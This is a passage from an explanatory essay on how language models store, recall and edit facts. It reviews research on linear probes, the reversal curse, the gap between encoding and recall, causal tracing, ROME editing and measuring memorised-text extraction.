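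(latitude, longitude) ≈ W·h + b

Here h is the vector, and the researchers chose the matrix W and the offset b to minimise the errors on one part of the list. They then tested the same W and b on places they had left out. In the largest model, the map accounted for roughly nine tenths of the variation in the coordinates of those places. Similar maps recovered the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. More flexible, non-linear maps did hardly any better, which suggests the information is there in a simple form.

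The name-cue objection applies here too. A vector that encodes only that a village has a French-sounding name is enough to estimate its longitude fairly well. The fit was indeed much weaker for places within New York City, where knowing the country or region doesn't help. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the map without any of the places in a given country, it tended to put those places in the right direction but not in the right position. They took this as weak evidence that the model had learned its own geography, which the fitted map converted to latitude and longitude.

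Simpler methods than a large language model can also produce a good fit. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) estimated the positions of American cities from how newspapers used their names, since writers tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. Someone who thinks that models contain only patterns of word use can point to this result and say that the coordinates are one more such pattern. Sutskever could reply that it supports his description of text as a projection of the world. Both would expect the readout to work, so its success isn't evidence for one view over the other.

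It also doesn't show that the model uses what the researchers read from the vector, because they chose the linear map W and the network may never compute anything like it. Calderon and colleagues relied on the model's answers because they consider it an open question how far measurements of internal states can establish that a model has a fact at all. Stronger evidence comes from changing the vector and seeing whether the output changes. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found directions in the vectors that track quantities such as a person's year of birth. When they shifted the vector further along the birth-year direction, the model gave later and later years. So for at least some dates, the model's answer depends on the part of the vector from which a linear map can read the date.

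## Is a fact stored apart from the words that taught it?

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 can supply nearly any fact from a Wikipedia article when given the text that precedes it. They may have stored the fact itself, or only the sentence that states it. Outsiders can't check which wordings were in these models' training data, so the clearest evidence comes from small models trained on text about invented people.

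### One wording and many

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. They trained a small model only on the biographies until it correctly predicted the first token of over 99% of these details. Then they trained it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. If the model had learned the facts from the biographies, it would only have to learn how questions work from the first half to answer those about the second.

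The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but still scored only 33% on them. A larger model still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li then left the model alone and changed the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different wordings, with the details in the same order | 41% |
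| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different wordings and different orders | 96.6% |

They attribute the difference to the cues the model learns to use. In a biography with a fixed order, Forger's birth date, home town, university and subject all come before her employer. A rule such as "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, so works for Meta" therefore lowers the loss as much as a link between Forger and Meta does. But a question about her employer contains only her name, so the rule doesn't help the model answer it. When the order varies, her name is the only cue that always comes before the employer.

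To check this, they trained a simple classifier to identify each detail from the model's internal vectors at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer 100% of the time at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier identified all six details almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

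A model might still be able to answer questions about obscure people, whom the web may describe only once, if its training text describes other people in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model on a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", who had five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed and the model had practised only on questions about celebrities. Apparently it had learned from the celebrities to attach details to names, and did the same for everyone else. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrities didn't have this effect, so the two groups' biographies probably have to be similar in form.

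Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, found a similar effect in much smaller networks. Their "facts" were 100 pairs of tokens. They trained networks on these pairs in up to nine of ten artificial contexts, then tested them in the contexts they had left out. In some designs, a network trained on each pair in very few contexts never learned to use it in a new one, however long it trained. More varied contexts slowed learning at first and helped only with enough training.

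A model can therefore recite a statement perfectly without being able to use the fact in it. When the training text is varied enough, the same kind of model learns the fact in a form it can use to answer questions it has never seen.

### The reversal curse

A model that has learned a fact from many wordings may still be able to recall it in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on 30 invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact came in 30 wordings, all with the description before the name. The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when a new prompt gave the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when the prompt gave the name.

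The researchers also taught the model facts with the name first. It could then describe the person from the name in half of the tests, but never named the person from the description. It gave the right name no higher probability than the name of another invented person. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other facts in both orders.

GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem with real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. When Berglund and colleagues asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked for the celebrity child of the parents it had named, it answered correctly 33% of the time. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in training, and GPT-4 may have learned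 to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama base models, which had not been trained to avoid such questions, showed the same gap.

The models can answer in either direction if the prompt contains the statement, so the difficulty is in what training leaves in the weights rather than in the logic. Berglund and colleagues sketch a possible explanation. When the model is trained on a sentence that begins "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is", training raises the score of "Uriah Hawthorne" as the continuation. The model never has to predict the composition from the composer in that sentence, so nothing strengthens the link in that direction.

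Other experiments support it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Training a model to fill gaps doesn't always solve the problem, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model that way on their set of biographies, it tended to predict a city from the state named beside it and failed to link the city to the person. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. They say the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare.

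You could answer both questions from one database entry. What GPT-3 learned is more like a printed telephone directory, which works well for finding a number from a name but is almost useless for finding a name from a number. GPT-3 still learned more than a memorised sentence, since it scored 96.7% on prompts it had never seen.

### Encoded but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues used their 2,150 Wikipedia facts to look for these problems in 13 recent models. One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The researchers set ten tasks for each fact, and each model attempted every task eight times.

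They distinguish between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model encodes the fact about Paterson if it can produce his name when it has the article up to that point. The prompt either breaks off just before the name or ends with a question in place of the unfinished sentence, and success with either is enough. To know the fact, the model must answer four questions without the article. Two of them ask for the bassist. The other two are reverse questions, which give Paterson's name and ask for the band. In symbols:

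g(q) = correct answers to q / (correct + incorrect answers to q)

encodes f: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks

knows f: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions

Calderon and colleagues always test encoding with thinking turned off, so that a model can't work out the answer from other facts. They test knowledge with thinking both on and off.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
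|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 77% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14% | 1% | 2% |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%.) Thinking reduced both figures to 11–12%. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family encoded more facts, but many of the added facts were hard to recall. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not recalled even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

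The gap between encoding a fact and knowing it looks wide because of how the terms are defined. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but knows it only if it passes all four others. GPT-5 could answer both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. A user who asked for the bassist's name would therefore fail to get it about one time in six, rather than one time in three.

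Calderon and colleagues compared pairs of questions, one close to the article's wording and the other more conversational, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. An article's popularity mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular articles, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

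Reverse questions became easier when the model could choose from four answers. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. But a model may not need a link from Paterson to the band to choose correctly. With "Love and Money" among the options, it could use a link from the band to Paterson, by starting from each option and checking whether it leads to him. Choosing the right band is good evidence that the fact is in the weights in some form, but it doesn't show that the link runs in both directions.

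### Could it be recitation?

More basically, a model can pass the encoding test by pure recitation, since the test only requires completing a passage in its original context. If you give Allen-Zhu and Li's one-biography model Forger's biography up to the employer's name, it will supply "Meta Platforms". By Calderon and colleagues' definition, that model encodes almost every fact about 100,000 people, yet it can answer questions about hardly any of those facts, and later training on questions did not fix this. They accept that recitation counts, and describe their definition as "encoding-via-memorization".

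Recitation can't account for everything the models encoded. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered new questions about 72% of the facts, and GPT-5 about 62%, without the article and without writing anything down first. It is uncertain whether recitation accounts for the facts that the models could complete in context but not recall.

Calderon and colleagues argue that these facts, too, are in the weights and are just hard to retrieve. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of those it hadn't encoded. The difference suggests that thinking mostly retrieves facts already in the weights. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistent, so it wasn't just producing a wider range of guesses.

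But a model that had only memorised the article might show the same pattern. While thinking, it could write out the opening of the article on Love and Money and then read off the answer. This could also work for a reverse question, since models can reverse a statement that is in their context. Models without thinking can't do this, which may be why Allen-Zhu and Li's model failed.

Paraphrasing the part of the article before Paterson's name and reordering its details would help to separate the two explanations. A model that had linked Paterson to the band should still supply his name, while one that relied on the original string of words should often fail. Calderon's second encoding task does this only to a small extent, because it changes only the last sentence. Under either explanation, the model has some information about Paterson.

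### Why thinking helps

Thinking can help a model answer a question like this, though it isn't obvious why, since there are no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with thinking on and off, sampling up to 100 answers to each question. Thinking raised the share of questions that a model got right at least once, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as complex didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that thinking mainly helped recall.

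They propose extra computation as one cause. Every token a model writes involves another pass through its layers, and later positions can use the results of earlier ones. To test whether this helps by itself, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from simple templates. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, performance on SimpleQA Verified declined.

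Real thinking averaged 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, so meaningless filler seems to provide much of the benefit on a single attempt. The advantage of real thinking was clearer when the model had many attempts.

The other proposed cause is that a model primes itself by recalling related facts. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers turned thinking off again and put the recalled facts in the prompt, leaving out any statement that gave the answer away. The model again answered Birendra. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, recalled facts worked considerably better than filler.

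The Nepal case looks rather like recitation, since a list of kings is a standard text and each name cues the next. People do much the same when they run through the alphabet to find the letter after Q. Priming can therefore help a model move either between linked facts or along a memorised sequence.

Priming is also risky because the model may invent the facts it uses. Gekhman and colleagues had another model check the intermediate facts with web search. When all of them were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 71.1% on EntityQuestions. When at least one was false, accuracy was 26.4% and 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to more errors at every stage, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct would have raised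 accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

Gekhman and colleagues connect the results with their 2025 work on "hidden knowledge", which looked for facts in a model's internal states and found that a model can encode a fact but still fail to produce it in a very large number of attempts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may only need a different prompt, and thinking is one way for a model to write that prompt itself.

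### One store or several

So far, the argument has assumed that a model has one record of a fact and varying success in reaching it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, question that assumption. They followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals and the instruments that musicians play, through the training of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies saved along the way. At each of 105 points in training, they tested every fact in six formats:

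- continuing a sentence
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing the right answer from four
- choosing the wrong answer from two
- judging a statement true or false

If all six formats draw on one store, a fact that the model can produce in one format should be available in any other format it has learned to handle. Elhelo and colleagues write this as a prediction about when fact f first appears in format t:

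E(f, t) ≤ max(first appearance of f in any other format, first step at which the model is competent in t)

They count the model as competent in a format once it reliably retrieves at least 25% of the facts in that format. Of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format that could test the prediction, 47.9% failed it. In a larger OLMo model with 32 billion weights, 50.3% failed, although this fell to 33.5% under a stricter standard for retrieval.

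A single store could still produce many of these failures. Facts enter the weights gradually, and a weak link between France and Paris may be enough to pick Paris from a list but not to produce it unprompted. This fits the finding that facts that first appeared in a format where the model chooses an answer seldom appeared on time in formats where it has to produce one, while facts it could already produce carried over much more often. Some failures may also occur because the model hasn't mastered the format, since it counts as competent in a format once it gets a quarter of the facts right.

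The evidence from inside the network is stronger. Elhelo and colleagues ran these experiments on the older OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 2, not on OLMo 3. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention and feed-forward components that the model needed for that combination and no other. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, switching off such a set for a country's official language cut accuracy in the target format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

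They also replaced the country's name in a prompt with meaningless letters, then copied in the chosen components' activity from an intact prompt. This restored 69–102% of the lost accuracy, so these components carry information about the answer.

If the components are separate, thinking could also help by letting the model use a different set. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components for one format in a Gemma 2 model, accuracy on the countries of landmarks fell by 20–72% without thinking but by 12–30% with it. Switching off the most damaging set from another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% without thinking but by 11–31% with it. A thinking model seems to reach the fact through components that it would normally use for other kinds of question, so some of what looks like finding a lost fact may be reaching it by another route.

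### What would decide between them

Someone who believes in a single store could still argue that Elhelo and colleagues found only the components specific to each format. Their search penalised any set of components whose removal harmed the same fact in other formats, so it was bound to miss shared ones. They acknowledge that other components may also contribute to the fact. A shared store would also save space, which matters because a weight can hold only about two bits of factual information.

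Allen-Zhu and Li's model correctly answered 96.6% of the questions about people who appeared in its training data only in biographies, so what it learned from statements must have been available when it answered questions. Some of the machinery for a fact may still be specific to one way of asking for it, but this result makes it hard to argue that the stores are wholly separate. The result is also awkward for the view that models hold only patterns of word use. A pattern that links Forger to Meta in a question absent from the training data functions as a stored fact, even if the model doesn't understand what Meta is.

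A modified version of Elhelo's search could test for a shared store. Researchers could train a model on varied biographies and teach it all six formats with examples about other people, so that lack of practice wouldn't explain a failure. They could then look for the smallest set of components whose removal stops the model from answering an open question about Forger's employer. The search would still penalise damage to facts about other people, but no longer to the same fact in other formats. If the model could still pick Meta from a list and complete a sentence about Forger's job, the formats would have largely separate stores. If it failed in all six formats but answered normally about everyone else, the result would be strong evidence for a shared store.

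## How a fact is looked up inside the network

When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", some part of its computation must retrieve the answer from the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Researchers have worked out roughly where this happens by blocking, corrupting and replacing parts of the computation. They mostly use prompts like this one, which name a subject (Michael Jordan) and a relation (the sport he plays) and leave the model to supply the attribute (basketball).

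### From a name to an answer

The lookup has three main steps.

1. At first, the running vector at "Jordan" could stand for a country or for any number of people. Attention in the early layers brings in "Michael" from the position before. The model needs the whole name, because Adam Smith has little in common with Adam Driver or Will Smith.
2. Feed-forward layers respond to the combination and add attributes such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Attention only reaches backwards, so nothing at this position can depend on the words "plays the sport of". The layers therefore add many attributes, whichever one the prompt goes on to ask for.
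3. At "of", the last position, attention collects the relation from the words just before it. It then draws on the vector at "Jordan" and picks out the sport.

Much of the evidence comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time, to find out when information reaches it. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the last position before the subject's attributes do.

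They also scored the vector at the end of the subject's name against the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. For Iron Man, the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2 included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers cancelled the output of several consecutive early feed-forward layers, but by less than 30% when they cancelled attention instead.

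For 68% of the prompts, at least one of GPT-2's attention layers added a vector at the last position whose top-scoring token was the answer. Feed-forward layers did this for 31%. When attention supplied the answer, that token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

Whether a word appears in a Wikipedia paragraph is a loose test of whether it is an attribute, and the vocabulary scores are approximate in early layers. The results from blocking attention don't depend on either measure.

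In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the second step neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They found that several feed-forward layers did the lookup together, and couldn't trace it to one layer or to particular neurons. They say they fell short of their main goal, and recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying its output.

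Attention can store facts too. Each attention layer contains parallel units called attention heads. In about 30% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked part of the subject's name to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts*, a 2024 paper on "additive mechanisms", describes recall as the sum of several contributions rather than a single chain of steps.

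### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read what a feed-forward layer does. Leaving out some constants, its output is

output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

- x is the running vector at one position.
- kᵢ is the i-th key, a list of weights as long as x. The product x · kᵢ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it is large when x contains the pattern that the key responds to.
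- f is a simple function that, in its commonest form, turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- vᵢ is the i-th value, a vector of weights that the layer adds to the running vector in proportion to the key's score.

Suppose one key scores 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", and the layer subtracts 1 from the total before applying f. "Michael Jackson" gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the layer adds nothing. "Michael Jordan" gets 2 − 1 = 1, so the layer adds the whole value vector, which might raise the scores of both "basketball" and "Chicago".

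Real layers are messier. The model that Geva and colleagues examined had 16 layers with 4,096 key-value pairs in each. For each of 160 random keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that drew the strongest response and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key, though these were patterns in text rather than facts about anyone. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics, such as television shows.

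The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-scoring token matched the next word of the key's strongest example at most 3.5% of the time, though this is far above chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its pairs' top predictions. You therefore can't expect to find Jordan's sport in a single pair.

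Most current models use a gated version of the feed-forward layer, which multiplies each key's score by a second score from another set of weights. The output is still a weighted sum of values. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested such layers and found the key-value pairs almost as easy to interpret as the output of separate networks that researchers train for that purpose. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) devised a way to build layers that store chosen facts as keys and values. This shows that feed-forward layers can store facts this way, but not that ordinary training makes them do so.

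### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looks for the vectors that matter most in recalling a fact. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
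3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean vector, at one position and one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

The measurement is the probability that the clean vector recovers:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 statements, noise lowered GPT-2's average probability for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what feed-forward layers had added there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. This fits the three steps well, although the method is different from blocking attention.

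### Editing a fact

To test whether the facts are in those feed-forward layers, Meng and colleagues tried rewriting them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix, W, which holds the values of a single middle layer. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts ending in "Space Needle" and average the layer's key scores at the last token. This gives a list of numbers, k*, that identifies the subject.
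2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Change W so that k* now produces v*, with the least disturbance to the layer's other outputs.

The last step has an exact formula:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, chosen so that W_new k* = v*

C records how the key scores vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text. Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and the layer's old output. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this structure can be used to identify which layer someone has edited.

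Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, one at a time. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train one layer on the new statement.

| GPT-2 | New answer beats the old one | Same, in other wordings | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

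In one test, researchers edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

An edit works in only one direction, the same pattern as the reversal curse. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model still completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as before, and changing both takes two edits. This makes sense if the edited layer responds to the vector for the Space Needle, since a prompt about Seattle doesn't produce that vector.

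More generally, critics object that edits do not carry over to implied facts. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France and know that a tourist in Seattle can't walk to it. The model may have separate associations for these facts, which the edit doesn't change, or it may answer without using the edited fact. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes take shortcuts on reasoning questions instead of recalling the relevant facts (*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*). Where an edit does carry over, the model may invent details, as it did with Curie's vaccine.

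This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep a model up to date by editing it. It matters less for the claim about where a fact is stored, because changing one entry in a database wouldn't correct the related entries either.

### Does the edited layer hold the fact?

Tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict how well an edit at that layer will work, although it should if the edit overwrites the stored fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could complete. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8%.

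ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods, and other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points.

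They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers, since every layer adds to the same running vector. ROME may therefore leave the old fact in place and add a new one that outweighs it. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact.

So ROME's success isn't good evidence that the edited layer originally held the fact. The tracing results don't depend on ROME's success, though. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows which vectors carry the information, and that the subject's last token has a special role.

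Another objection is that most of this work used GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models. The GPT and Llama models mostly followed the earlier pattern. In models from Alibaba's Qwen family, restoring early attention at the subject's last token had a large effect, and the researchers conclude that these models store many facts in attention. They report the same for several DeepSeek models, but those were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further. The Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further behaved more like Llama, so the result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own designs.

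Their other tests give mixed evidence about where facts are stored. When they kept the most important feed-forward layers corrupted, a small Qwen model lost 84% of the restoration effect, compared with 8% when they did the same to attention layers. They argue that information can get around a blocked attention layer by other paths. When they removed the output of early attention layers, Qwen's vectors lost many of the words related to the subject. But early attention also joins the parts of a name. Without it, the model might not connect "Jordan" with "Michael", and the attributes would be missing even if the feed-forward layers held every fact. The Qwen results show that early attention matters for recall, but it is less clear that the facts are stored there.

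### Facts in the arrangement of vectors

On the key-value reading, facts are in the feed-forward weights, and storing more facts takes more of those weights. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe an alternative in which the facts are in the vectors that represent entities. Jordan's vector would be roughly a sum:

vector for Jordan ≈ code for his sport + code for his team + code for his birthplace + …

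A small feed-forward network then selects the part that matches the relation. It uses a general way of picking out a sport, a team or a birthplace, which requires no information about Jordan.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can recall R facts about each of N subjects with vectors of length 6R log N + 1. Doubling the number of subjects lengthens each vector by only a fixed amount. Every subject needs its own vector, so this doesn't much reduce the total number of weights, but most of them are in the table of starting vectors, which a model has anyway.

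They then trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 facts each. Subject vectors of length 128 were enough for perfect recall when training could adjust them. When the researchers fixed these vectors at random values, recalling all 16 facts per subject required a length of 512.

They also froze a trained model, made up new facts, and calculated subject vectors that encoded those facts in the same way. The network got a substantial share of them right with no further training. It had never seen these facts, so it must have learned a general method of selection.

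When the vectors were too short to hold everything, around 80% of the wrong answers were other facts about the right subject, like giving Jordan's team instead of his sport. The researchers note that these errors resemble hallucinations, but they haven't tested the connection in real language models.

In real models, the researchers fitted linear maps from the vector at the end of a name to the vocabulary entry for the answer. On facts that three Llama and Qwen models could already complete, the maps ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. The maps worked best on vectors from about three quarters of the way through the network. The researchers only read these vectors and did not change them to see whether the answers changed too.

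The two accounts may be compatible. "Michael Jordan" takes more than one token, so it has no starting vector of its own, and earlier layers have to assemble one. Key-value memories could supply the attributes that go into the sum, and later layers could select among them.

The theory also suggests why writing out intermediate steps should help with a question like "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer in one pass, the constructions need either a feed-forward layer whose width grows with the number of facts or vectors whose length grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the model writes the wife's name first, that name has its own vector, and one more simple lookup gives her mother's name. This can't be the whole explanation of why thinking helps recall, since Gekhman and colleagues found that it helps with simple questions too.

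### Facts, text or word patterns

When ROME changed a model's answer in one wording, the answer also changed in 96% of other wordings. This favours the view that the model holds a link between a subject and an attribute, not only sentences. Unlike a database record, this link is spread over many key-value pairs and works in one direction. The model may also use different components to reach it for different question formats. These experiments mostly used facts that the models could already complete from short prompts, so they provide little evidence about facts that a model can produce only in the original passage, or about where it stores passages it can recite.

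ROME's test wordings also kept the subject's name the same, so the link might still depend on that exact string. Work by Templeton and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz cite, makes this less likely. It found a direction in the vectors of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in other languages and in pictures. When the team greatly amplified this direction, the model generated replies saying it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that counts of which words follow which can't explain how these models work, although they accept that models also use such patterns. The key that responds to "substitutes" looks like one such pattern.

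Bender and colleagues could accept all of this, because nothing in the lookup connects the word "basketball" to an actual ball. The mechanism rules out the crudest version of the word-pattern view but does not affect the argument about meaning.

There is also some freedom in calling the operation a lookup at all. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that you can describe any multiplication by a weight matrix in two ways: as combining inputs to detect a pattern, or as using each input to retrieve a stored list of weights. The arithmetic is identical. He suggests separating the two by checking how far each output depends on a single input:

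connectivity ratio = largest weight into the output / sum of all weights into it

The ratio uses the absolute values of the weights, which connect interpretable features rather than single neurons. A ratio near 1 would suggest retrieval, since nearly all the weight comes from one input, such as "Michael Jordan", while a ratio near 0 would suggest pattern detection. If the ratios in a trained model fell into two clear groups, retrieval would be a distinct operation in the network and not just a convenient way of describing it. Beckmann has proposed this experiment but not yet run it.

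## How much context brings out a memorised passage

Models need widely varying amounts of the original text before they reproduce the rest of a memorised passage. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, can regenerate nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from six tokens. Models reproduce some other passages only when given several hundred tokens of the preceding text. For most training text, no prompt length that researchers have tried has worked.

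### Measuring extraction

The standard test, discoverable extraction, splits a passage of training text into a prefix and a suffix. Researchers prompt the model with the prefix and generate a continuation by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The test succeeds if the continuation exactly matches the suffix, which is usually 50 tokens long, or two or three lines of print.

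A single yes or no leaves out a good deal. Because most applications draw tokens at random, the same prefix may lead to the suffix on one attempt and to something else on the next. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore asks how many attempts a user would need for a given chance of getting the suffix. The answer depends on p, the probability of the whole suffix on one attempt, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

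p = p(s₁ | prefix) × p(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × p(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here s₁ to s₅₀ are the tokens of the suffix. A single run of the model over the passage gives the probability of every true token, so finding p does not require drawing thousands of samples.

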